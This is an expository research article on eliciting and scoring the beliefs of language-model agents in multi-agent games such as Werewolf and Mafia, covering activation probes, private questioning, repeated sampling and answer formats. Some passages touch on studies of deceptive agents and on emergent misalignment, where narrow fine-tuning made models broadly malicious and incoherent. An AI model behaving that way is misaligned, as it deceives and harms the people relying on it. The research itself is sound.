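# Eliciting and scoring the beliefs of language-model agents in multi-agent experiments

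## What counts as a belief of a simulated agent

Belief elicitation means finding out what someone takes to be true, and how firmly, by asking them or observing their choices. Economists and psychologists developed its methods on human subjects, and researchers now apply them in experiments where several language models play a game, hold a debate or live in a simulated society. Interpreting the results often requires knowing what the agents believe. For example, a false statement is a lie only if the agent believed it was false, and a changed answer counts as persuasion only if the agent's belief changed too.

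Werewolf, a party game closely related to Mafia, is a small example of the problem. In one such game there are seven players, each run by a language model. The game engine, an ordinary program, secretly makes two players werewolves and the other five villagers. The werewolves know who each other are, but a villager knows only its own role. Every night the werewolves remove a villager, and every day the survivors talk and then vote one player out. Ben and Finn are the werewolves, and Ada is a villager.

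Each player is an agent, which consists of a language model, its instructions, its assigned persona and the conversation it has seen so far. Ben's role is a hidden state, a fact that the experimenter knows and the agent has to infer. Before anyone speaks, Ada has no more reason to suspect one player than another, so a sensible probability that Ben is a werewolf is two in six. By the second day Ben has defended Finn twice, and Ada's probability might be 0.7. This is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. Ada may also think that Cleo, another villager, trusts Ben, which is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what another agent believes. A werewolf needs many second-order beliefs because it has to keep track of who suspects it.

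The engine's log records the facts needed to check whether Ada is right about Ben, but not what Ada believes. Experimenters can try to find that out in four ways. They can ask Ada in a separate call to the model, whose answer the other players never see. They can have Ada choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the names of the surviving players. They can infer the belief that would explain Ada's decisions, chiefly its votes. Or they can use an activation probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a variable from the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text).

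These routes can give conflicting results. Ada might answer 0.7 for Ben and then vote against Cleo. The answer may have been wrong, the vote may have been tactical, or Ada may have had no belief to find. Which of these explanations are possible depends on what counts as an agent's belief.

### Belief as what predicts action

One answer comes from interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind associated with Daniel Dennett. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied it to language models. Under their definition, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes as a starting point, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition does not require inner experience. For example, Ada believes that Ben is a werewolf if crediting Ada with that belief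 and a desire for the villagers to win lets an observer predict Ada's votes, accusations and answers.

Being predictable is not enough for an agent to count as having beliefs. A player that always votes for the first name on the list is perfectly predictable, but its votes can be explained without beliefs. Wilder argues in a blog post on "LLM psychology" that the predictions have to follow from beliefs and goals in an orderly way. They also require a standard for what a rational agent would conclude from the evidence, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. Wilder concedes that people fall short of such standards too, so the question is how far short an agent can fall before it stops being useful to describe it as having beliefs. Strong current models do fairly well by this measure. Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a model's responses about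 a Werewolf player from a single number inferred from the model's other responses.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They doubt that behaviour alone will identify stable beliefs in a system that only produces text, whereas its internals can be inspected directly. They want to find an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses in producing its text. They set four criteria for such a tag, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

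Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. For Ada, these include its own role and the name of whoever left the game yesterday, but not Ben's role. Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with each other. If "Ben is a werewolf" scores high, "Ben is a villager" must score low, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning must not change its score. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, for statements about players as well as about capital cities. Use requires the tags to affect the model's behavior. If an experimenter edits Ada's activations so that "Ben is a werewolf" is tagged false, Ada's vote should tend to change.

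No single criterion is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein point to activation probes that earlier researchers had trained for accuracy alone, on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Use is the hardest of the four criteria to test, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goal. For example, a villager and a werewolf both play better if they know whom Cleo suspects, but they will act on that knowledge in opposite ways.

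The inner and outer approaches can be combined. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. But an agent could pass one test and fail the other, so a study that reports what "the agent believed" should state which test it used.

### The case against

Many researchers think that the vocabulary of belief is a mistake here. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to a dialogue agent. The model simulates characters, which can appear to have beliefs to the extent that the model plays them convincingly, and with such a system "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, researchers can say what Ada believes as they might say what a character on stage believes, but they are describing the character and not the model that plays it. *Simulacra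 as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) lets researchers keep the everyday words on those terms, and grants that there is little to distinguish role-play from the real thing when a model just answers factual questions.

A stronger objection applies to the private question itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, Ada's "0.7" is not a report of anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the milder position that models are cultural technologies like the printing press, and that their text inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the training data. They find this position hard to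 reconcile with cases in which a model uses a new name for a new thing. An interpretationist can explain such cases by attributing attitudes to the model itself.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the older argument that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track who is lying because that helps it predict what the players will say next, though whether it does is an empirical question.

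Experimenters can accept much of the sceptics' case and still study agents' beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, and leaves open whether that amounts to real belief. Human beliefs are also a less firm standard than sceptics sometimes assume. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker criticised for using the word "belief" replies that people's beliefs also vary with the method of asking and often fail to explain their decisions. That seems right, and it is enough for claims about prediction. It helps less with claims about deception, because readers will naturally take "the agent knew" to mean more than "a character in the text acted as if it knew".

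### Three things that papers call belief

The role-play view also implies that what an agent says in character may differ from what the model represents as true, which researchers can test. So it matters where a supposed belief came from, and papers on multi-agent experiments use "belief" for states with quite different origins.

Some of a simulated agent's beliefs are knowledge from training, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the parameters that training sets, so every agent built on the model shares it. Other beliefs are inferences from the game so far, such as one player's suspicion of another, and last only while the transcript remains in the model's input. The experimenter can also assign beliefs by writing opinions into an agent's instructions, such as "You think the new tax is unfair." Simulations of pluralistic ignorance, in which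 members of a group misjudge each other's private views, rely on assigned beliefs.

Assigning an agent a belief gives the experimenter a known starting point, but the agent may state the belief without holding it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. The study used activation probes to check whether a model came to represent as true false statements that the persona would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Instructions alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time but changed its internal representation of truth little. Further training on 300 in-character answers per persona also had little effect on that representation. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, the persona's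 false beliefs rose by 0.05. When a challenger asked "Are you sure?", the model stood by them only 14% of the time.

The same researchers found deeper change in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model broadly malicious. False claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time across all the topics tested.

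This question is still open. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal direction for true and false did depend on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues also chose claims that contradict what the model learned in training. Training doesn't contradict an assigned opinion such as "you distrust Ben", so an agent may adopt it more deeply. Until someone shows that agents do, experiments that assign opinions and track their spread measure how agents handle instructions rather than how they form beliefs.

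### Which entity does the believing

All seven players may run on the same model. If the model is the believer, it is certain that Ben is a werewolf, because that is in Ben's instructions, and at the same time merely suspicious, because it is not in Ada's. Describing the game that way is of little use. Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly for this kind of reason, since its behaviour differs wildly between contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one chip serves many conversations at once and successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres.

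That leaves what philosophers call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one particular conversation, regardless of where the computing happens. Chalmers prefers the thread, which survives even if another model takes over halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because a model stores internal vectors for each word it reads and uses them at every later step. These vectors carry far more information than the text does, and a different model cannot use them. It has to reread the transcript and build its own, which may have different content. If they are right, an experimenter who swaps the model behind Ada at midday may replace Ada's suspicions even though the transcript stays the same.

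Jonathan Birch denies that anything except the text persists through a conversation, and calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that a character exists in the exchange between user and model, as each models the other's mind. They consider the character real if attributing beliefs to it is the efficient way to predict the conversation. Their argument depends on one participant being human, so it is an open question whether seven models talking among themselves sustain characters in the same way.

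The remaining candidate is the persona. Beckmann and Butlin take this option seriously when the persona is a stable profile that recurs across conversations, as the helpful assistant does. A villager invented for a single game may well not qualify.

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this dispute by having a model reason about a case, such as how likely a given player was to be the werewolf. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each case and drew several independent probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case was associated with which piece of reasoning they came from. Evidence from a different piece still helped predict a model's answers, though usually less well than evidence from the same piece. So instances of one model have a lot in common, but their estimates diverge as they reason separately.

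For hidden states, the sensible unit is the instance with everything in its context, including private reasoning, and for knowledge from training it is the model. Sometimes the unit may also have to include external memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares many agents' external memory to a notebook that its owner reliably consults, which some philosophers count as part of the owner's mind. If Ada rereads a file of notes every morning, some of what Ada believes may be in the file.

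### What economists learned from asking people

Experimental economists faced a similar problem decades earlier, because choices alone do not reveal beliefs. The same choice can come from different mixtures of belief and preference. A vote against Ben, for example, may express suspicion or a wish to side with the majority. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, therefore asked subjects for their beliefs directly and paid them by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by reporting the probability they hold. A common version pays 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² if it does not, where *x* is the reported probability. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by reporting 0.7 and 70 cents by reporting 1.

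Nyarko and Schotter found that a learning model built on players' stated beliefs fitted play better than two other models, one of them a reinforcement model in which players repeat what has worked before. Estimates could also change greatly when they used stated beliefs instead of the usual observable proxies.

However, eliciting beliefs can change how people act. In *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox had pairs of people repeatedly play matching pennies, a game that one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Eliciting beliefs with a scoring rule, which ties payment to accuracy, changed how some of them played, but only in the early rounds and only for players with very lopsided payoffs. Asking what they expected without paying them had no such effect. Beliefs inferred from an opponent's past moves could also predict a player's actions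 better than the player's own statements, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Surveys by Schlag and colleagues (2015) and Charness and colleagues (2021) stress how hard any elicitation method is to validate. According to the summary of these surveys in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), beliefs are unobservable and asking about them may shape them, so researchers often judge a method by how well its answers predict what people do.

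Language models remove one of these difficulties. An experimenter can copy Ada at noon on the second day, put the question to a hundred copies and discard them all without affecting the Ada in the game. Yamin and colleagues use this to elicit beliefs and actions in separate contexts, so that neither affects the other. By Beckmann and Butlin's account, the same model rereading the same transcript rebuilds almost the same internal state. But the copies must also include Ada's private reasoning, which accounts for half of the variation in Smolin and Wilder's data.

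Rewarding accuracy is harder with a model than with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model cannot receive money and that nobody knows whether it would care about it. Promising Ada points for accuracy only adds text to the prompt. This may change Ada's answer, but a scoring rule guarantees sincere reports only from a subject who wants the reward. Yamin and colleagues add that fine-tuning may have taught a model to state distorted probabilities regardless of the probabilities it acts on. The experimenter therefore has to check whether Ada's 0.7 is sincere against other evidence, such as Ada's votes or activations.

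## Asking an agent privately during a run

An experimenter needs little more than a copy of an agent's context to ask it a private question. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, 2026) is an open-source testbed that asks such questions throughout seven-player games of Mafia, each with two Mafia, one doctor and four villagers.

### The procedure

Suppose Ben has just told the group that Cleo is acting strangely. The game engine pauses before anyone replies. It copies the messages in Ada's context, including the rules, Ada's role and everything Ada has seen and said. It adds a question to the end of the copy, for example a request to score every living player for suspicion in a format that a program can read. When the model answers, the engine logs the raw text and the scores, labelled with the round, the last public message and the player, and then discards the copy. It does the same for every other living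 player. The game then resumes from the players' original messages, which contain neither the questions nor the answers.

The engine repeats this after every public message and every private night action. Its standard questions cover each player's role, a ranking of suspects, how each of the other players regards the agent, and, on the agent's own turn, what it plans to do. Because the engine assigned the roles, it can score first-order answers immediately. It scores a second-order answer such as "Cleo suspects me" by comparing it with Cleo's own report at the same step.

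Questioning agents privately takes many model calls. In one batch of 32 games, it added about 631 calls per game, compared with 27 for the play itself. Small settings also matter. An early version capped answers at 400 tokens (word fragments), which cut off 73% of the answers about roles. Raising the cap to 960 tokens solved the problem.

Questioning agents less often uses less compute. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) questions agents before and after each encounter in a simulated clinic, where agents playing medical specialists see the same child in turn and write to a shared record. This shows whether an encounter changed an agent's view, but not which remark changed it. Researchers can also replay the case with one change, such as a different laboratory result or question format. Changing the question format alone affected how soon the paediatrician agent settled on a diagnosis.

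### Asking inside the move, and feeding answers back

Other experiments ask the agent to state its belief in the same response as its move, for example by saying whom it suspects and then voting. This takes less compute than asking a copy, and also has the advantage that the suspicion and the vote come from the same reasoning. A copy of Ada reasons separately, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that it may reach a somewhat different estimate from the one Ada acts on.

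The drawback is that the question becomes part of the agent's input and can change how it acts. *Playing repeated games with large language models* shows this with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players both gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Against a partner that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could correctly predict the partner's next move from the fifth round when asked. When the researchers had it make the prediction before choosing, it began to alternate too. In an experiment with 195 people, GPT-4 also coordinated more often with human partners when prompted this way. An experimenter who always asked for a prediction before each move would have seen GPT-4 predict and coordinate well, and would have missed that it didn't use its predictions unless prompted to make them. GPT-4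 is several generations old, and a current model that reasons before each move may make such predictions anyway, so the effect could be smaller now.

Text about beliefs can change how an agent plays even if the agent did not write it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) decoded beliefs from a model's activations and wrote them into its prompt. The model's choices changed a great deal, but its payoffs did not consistently improve. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to track role probabilities in nine-player Werewolf and added them to the agents' contexts. Over 200 pairs of games with matched random seeds, the village side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39%.

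The researchers do not know why supplying beliefs to the agents affected the game as it did. The agents' actions agreed with the supplied beliefs only about 21% of the time, and giving beliefs to the werewolves alone helped the village more than giving them to the village alone. So an experimenter who leaves beliefs in the context an agent uses to choose its actions can expect some effect on the game, but cannot easily predict its direction.

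A third design keeps an agent's answers out of the game but includes them in later questions to that agent. Karpov's engine does this for some questions, and he warns that showing an agent its previous assessment may make it more committed regardless of the evidence. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, rely on this design more heavily. They ask a model what it believes about two Werewolf players, show it an accusation that one makes against the other along with its own earlier answer, and ask how far its belief has shifted. They include the earlier answer because a model asked twice from scratch may reassess the whole game instead of the accusation. They acknowledge that the earlier answer may act as an anchor, and leave the comparison with independent questions to future work.

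Evidence suggests that seeing its earlier answer can strongly anchor a model's later one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had the model Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then answer again, in some conditions with advice from a fictitious second model. Across all conditions, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was 21 points above that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The gap was 0.1 points when the first answer was hidden.

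When shown a wrong answer to a trivial question about even numbers, the model replaced it about three times in four, so it was not just copying. But if each new question includes Ada's earlier suspicions, Ada's answers will probably make those suspicions look steadier than they are, and an accusation will seem to have moved Ada less than it did. It is safer to ask before and after the accusation without including the earlier suspicions, and to treat questions that include them as a separate condition.

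### Does questioning disturb the game?

Karpov checked the isolation in two ways. He first searched the acting agents' saved contexts, 113,794 messages in all, for text from the questions and found none. This is strong evidence of isolation when the model runs behind a stateless interface, which keeps nothing between calls, because one call can then pass only text to the next. It doesn't rule out effects inside the provider's systems. On a local server, the extra calls may also change how the server groups requests, which can alter results slightly.

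The search does not measure the quality of the answers. Isolation keeps the question from affecting the game, but the copy of Ada still reads the question, and its wording may influence the answer. An early version of MafiaScope's question about how others see the agent included a hint that players may sense when someone suspects them. Karpov later compared five games with the hint and five without. Agents overestimated how many players suspected them under both wordings, but ten games are too few to rule out that the hint increased the overestimate.

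His other check compared outcomes. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questioning and 89 of 120 without it, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the effect of questioning runs from −15.3 to +7.1 points, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a 10-point drop in the Mafia's win rate. An effect as large as the one Gao and colleagues observed would lie outside the interval. An experimenter would need about 1,260 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 5% significance level.

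Win rate is also a blunt measure, since questioning might change what players say without changing who wins. The search for leaked text is therefore better evidence that questioning did not affect play, and the comparison of win rates is mainly a check for large, unexpected effects.

### What the answers showed

Private answers are more useful if they predict behaviour. In Karpov's main batch of 30 games, played by a DeepSeek model, agents voted against the player they had ranked most suspicious just before the vote in 176 of 204 cases (86%). This count excludes rankings that were incomplete or tied at the top. The match was weaker in the 32-game batch, where doctors and villagers voted against their top suspect 65% of the time, compared with 27% expected from random voting.

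In the same batch, answers that agents gave after voting matched the vote 95% of the time, presumably because an agent can see its own vote when it ranks the suspects. A study that asks after the vote will therefore overstate how well beliefs predict actions. Even if an answer given before the vote predicts it correctly, that doesn't show that the belief caused the vote. The same model answers the question and casts the vote, using nearly the same transcript, and it may choose the most prominent name in the transcript both times.

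Mafia players' votes are a poor check on their beliefs, because they know who their partner is and have good reason not to vote for that player. In the 32-game batch, Mafia players voted for players they privately identified as Mafia about as often as chance would predict.

The agents were much worse at judging what others thought of them. In the main batch, they predicted that another player suspected them 2.63 times as often as other players reported suspecting them. The ratio was 1.53 in the 32-game batch and 1.62 in games played by GPT-4o-mini. Innocent players accounted for most of the excess in the 32-game batch, with a ratio of 1.84 against 1.08 for the Mafia, which would be surprising if guilty players' caution caused the overestimates.

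This ratio compares two reports, and its size depends on how the experimenter converts one into the other. Karpov counts Cleo as suspecting Ada if Cleo guesses that Ada is Mafia with a confidence of at least 50 out of 100. Vaguer distrust counts as neutral. In the 32-game batch, lowering the threshold to 30 reduced the ratio from 1.53 to 1.32, and raising it to 70 increased the ratio to 3.05. The direction of the error was the same at each threshold, but the figure of 2.63 times depends partly on the scoring rule. The agents' stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, which makes any threshold somewhat arbitrary.

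### Asking the same question again

If Ada names Ben as the chief suspect, another copy of Ada, asked the same question at the same moment, might name someone else. Psychologists call the consistency of repeated answers test-retest reliability. It is hard to measure in people, because they remember their first answer and their opinions may change in the meantime. Restoring the agent from a saved state before asking again avoids both problems.

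Karpov asked for suspicion rankings five times at each of nine saved states, which gives ten pairs of answers per state and 90 in total. The top suspects differed in 42 pairs. All of these disagreements came from the introduction and night phases, with 30 in the 40 pairs from introductions and 12 in the 20 from night. There were none in the 30 pairs from voting and discussion.

During introductions, nobody has done anything suspicious yet. An agent picking at random from six other players would name different suspects in five out of six pairs of answers, or 83%, which is not far from the 75% that Karpov observed. In the opening round of the main batch, where agents could answer "Unknown", players outside the Mafia did so in 2,315 of their 2,526 role assessments. The ranking question, however, required agents to name a top suspect even when they had none. So at least some of the disagreement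 looks like uncertainty, and it doesn't prove that the agents had no beliefs.

Results from Kumaran and colleagues also support this reading. When they hid Gemma's first answer from it and gave it no advice, it gave a different answer steadily less often as its initial confidence rose. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, not from any stated confidence. This pattern is expected if the model changes its answer on re-asking because it is unsure.

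Still, the unreliability matters for any study of how beliefs change. In Karpov's 32-game batch, an agent's top suspect changed between consecutive rounds of questioning 48.7% of the time, and about half of those changes went back to someone the agent had suspected before. These changes may partly reflect unreliable answers, since agents asked the same question again with nothing changed in between gave a different answer 46.7% of the time. The two samples cover different mixes of game phases, so the rates are not directly comparable. But a change of suspect after Ben's speech is evidence of persuasion only if such changes are more common than when the agent is asked twice with no speech in between.

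Sometimes a model has no stable state to report. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a version of twenty questions. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the first model, in a separate branch of the conversation, which item it had chosen. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, to 0 where they could.

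GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things. The rate was about 38% for both with DeepSeek-v3.1, and 17% and 11% with Seed-1.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number on every turn but its named thing on only 12% of turns. The choice changed at least once in nearly every game. These are all older models, and newer ones may do better.

A judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's public answers, so an observer reading only the conversation would have concluded that it was sticking to its choice. The drift probably occurred because the choice was not written anywhere, so each branch came up with an item that fit the answers so far. It largely depended on this missing record, since the models needed the chosen target in their context to keep to it. Uncertainty about evidence cannot explain the drift, because the model was supposed to have chosen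 the item itself.

In Werewolf, Ada's role is written in the instructions, and a new copy of Ada can rebuild a suspicion of Ben from the transcript. But a werewolf's plan to frame Cleo tomorrow may be in neither the instructions nor the transcript. If the engine discards private reasoning between turns, asking about that plan may produce a new one each time.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* seems at first to be contrary evidence. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had a judge model group the answers so that no speaker could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that contradictions could not be attributed to ambiguity or indifference. They measured the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if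 all 20 answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average score of 0.06, and each gave 20 compatible answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. This fits the results from Mafia, in that models' answers are consistent when a question has a clear answer and vary when it doesn't. Graham and colleagues caution that a low score does not show that a model is coherent, because they chose questions on which contradictions are hard to excuse.

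Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of data were far less consistent. One trained to write insecure code scored 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so the agents of most interest in deception experiments may also be the ones whose private answers are least repeatable. Some of these models had also lost general ability, which may account for part of the incoherence. Adding an equal number of ordinary examples to the training data restored consistency in the two models where this was tried.

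### How many repeats

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or sampling until the 95% interval for the mean is narrow enough, such as ±0.2 on a five-point scale. Repeated runs are needed even at temperature 0, because rounding differences and unannounced model updates can still change answers. Luo and colleagues' results give another reason to repeat the question, since an agent that gives the same answer every time in one state may not do so at the next turn. Reusing stored responses hides this variation. Moore and colleagues reuse saved answers so that others can reproduce their simulations exactly, but have to bypass the store to measure real variation.

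If an agent's repeated probability answers have a standard deviation *s*, estimating their mean to within ±*w* takes about (1.96*s*/*w*)² repeats. If Ada's answers about Ben have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, five repeats give a mean accurate to about ±0.13, which is too coarse to detect the effect of most single remarks. Narrowing that to ±0.05 takes about 35 repeats.

When the answer is a name, a few unanimous answers are only weak evidence that the agent would always give that name. An agent that names Ben 80% of the time will name him five times out of five in about a third of attempts, so the three states at which Karpov found no disagreement may not be perfectly stable. The same agent would name Ben twenty times out of twenty in only about 1% of attempts. The agent should also reason afresh for each repeat, because copies that all start from the same finished reasoning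 will agree more than the agent's uncertainty warrants.

Averages over many questions are much steadier than single answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), GPT-5.4 filled in questionnaires 20 times each for 28 simulated respondents. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores due to differences between respondents rather than between repeats, was 0.93, compared with 0.78 in published human studies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs when it compared whole models. But these scores combine many items, so errors in individual answers largely cancel, and a researcher can't use them to judge how far to trust Ada's single answer about Ben.

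Repeating a prompt also helps distinguish the effect of rewording it from the ordinary variation between answers. Yamin and colleagues compared a standard prompt with one framed in terms of squared error. For two GPT configurations and a DeepSeek model, rewording the prompt changed the reported probabilities about as much as repeating it did, so there was no sign that the new framing mattered.

Repeating questions more often cannot make up for running too few games. If the typical belief has variance *a* between games and repeated answers have variance *b*, then the average over *G* games with *k* repeats each has variance *a*/*G* + *b*/(*Gk*). When *a* and *b* are equal, one answer from each of 100 games gives a third of the variance of five answers from each of 20 games, though the extra games cost more to run. Researchers need many games to support a claim about how agents in general respond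 to accusations. If they want to know what Ada believed before one decisive vote, they need many repeats at that point. Repeating each of MafiaScope's questions five times would take more than 3,000 calls a game, so it makes sense to save the states just before and after the events of interest and repeat the questions only there.

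## Forced-choice questions and other answer formats

Repeating a question shows how steady an answer is, but each repeat limits the agent's possible answers in the same way. Suppose it is the first afternoon of the Werewolf game. The werewolves have removed one villager, and Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn are still alive. An experimenter who wants to know whether Ada suspects Ben can ask her in at least seven ways.

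| Format | Question to Ada | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Ben a werewolf? | How sure Ada is, or that Ada has no view |
| Multiple choice | Who is most likely to be a werewolf: Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve or Finn? | The strength of the suspicion, any second suspect, and anything not on the list |
| Likert scale | How far do you agree that Ben is a werewolf, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree)? | Whether 3 means even odds or no opinion |
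| Ranking | Rank the five players from most to least suspicious. | How far apart they are, and whether Ada suspects anyone at all |
| Numerical probability | What is the probability that Ben is a werewolf? | How much evidence the number rests on |
| Top candidates with a remainder | Name up to three suspects, give a probability for each, and give the total left for everyone else. | How the remainder divides among the others |
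| Open text, labelled by a judge model | What do you make of Ben? | Whatever Ada does not mention or the judge misreads |

### Doubt, "unknown" and unlisted answers

A yes/no answer records the least information of these formats. Ada would presumably answer "yes" whether her probability was 0.55 or 0.95, so the format can miss most of the effect of a persuasive speech. Models may also favour one of the two words. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no version produced between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent to the second option. Braun concludes that models lean towards answering "no", whatever "no" means in the question.

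A preference for whichever option comes first could also explain much of his result. The neutral question always listed the same option first, and all five models moved towards the second option under both wordings. When the question was "Do you disagree that...?", a model that kept its neutral answers would have said "no" whenever it had earlier picked the first option. Llama 3.1 8B had picked the first option 2,915 times but said "no" only 1,390 times. Either way, yes/no answers are still unreliable in newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports extreme leanings towards one answer in current models, including reasoning models. A simple check is to ask another copy of Ada whether Ben is a villager. If both copies say "no", at least one of the answers does not reflect a belief about Ben.

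A multiple-choice question can record doubt only if it includes an option for it. Karpov's role question offered "Unknown", but his ranking question had no such option. Role labels and rankings can also diverge later in a game, once agents have formed suspicions. In one game Karpov describes, the agent Bailey moved another player, Gray, to the top of its suspicion ranking after a critical speech. Bailey still labelled Gray a villager, with confidence down only from 80 to 75, and then voted for Gray. These answers are compatible, since the most suspicious player can still be more likely innocent than not. But a researcher who recorded only the ranking would conclude that the speech changed Bailey's mind, while one who recorded only the label would conclude that it did not.

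A Likert scale has no separate option for "unknown". Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to three small models as multiple choice, on Likert scales and as open questions. They had to treat answers near the middle of the scale as "unknown", although a midpoint can also express a considered view that the evidence is balanced. In one item, a girl asks to move up to advanced maths and a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. When asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in the multiple-choice format, strongly disagreed on the Likert scale that it was the boy, and answered "The boy" to the open question. Across the study, changing the format sometimes reversed which model looked more biased.

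A probability records how unsure Ada is, and in Werewolf the experimenter can also check that her answers are consistent. Two of the five players are werewolves, so her five probabilities should add up to two, and with no evidence each should be 0.4. But she could also give Ben 0.4 because the evidence that he is a werewolf and the evidence that he isn't are equally strong, so the experimenter should ask separately whether she has any basis for a view.

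Small details of the procedure can also make a model appear more uncertain than it is. The standard prompt that Yamin and colleagues used shows a sample answer of 0.50 for "no" and 0.50 for "yes", which might lead an unsure model to answer close to 0.50. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of agents that ask questions to identify an unknown animal, records 0.5 whenever a program cannot read the model's stated probability. This happened in fewer than one in a thousand cases, but with a less reliable model, formatting errors would look like uncertainty.

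An experimenter can easily leave out possible answers in a diagnosis or a negotiation, where nobody can list them all. This is less of a problem in Werewolf, where the game engine has a full list of players. To allow for unlisted answers, the experimenter can ask the agent for probabilities on a few candidates and on "something else". If the probability of "something else" is large, the experimenter knows that the list is missing something, but not what. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) suggests letting the list grow during a run, but only when new evidence introduces a candidate, so that agents can't add one just because others keep mentioning it. The experimenter then has to compare beliefs over lists of different lengths.

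### One clinician, three formats

Moore and colleagues used a disputed diagnosis to test the effect of answer format. In their simulated case, a seven-year-old girl suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Real specialists disagree about whether infections can cause this. One possible diagnosis, PANS, is based on the abrupt onset and allows for several triggers. Another, PANDAS, attributes the symptoms to streptococcal infection.

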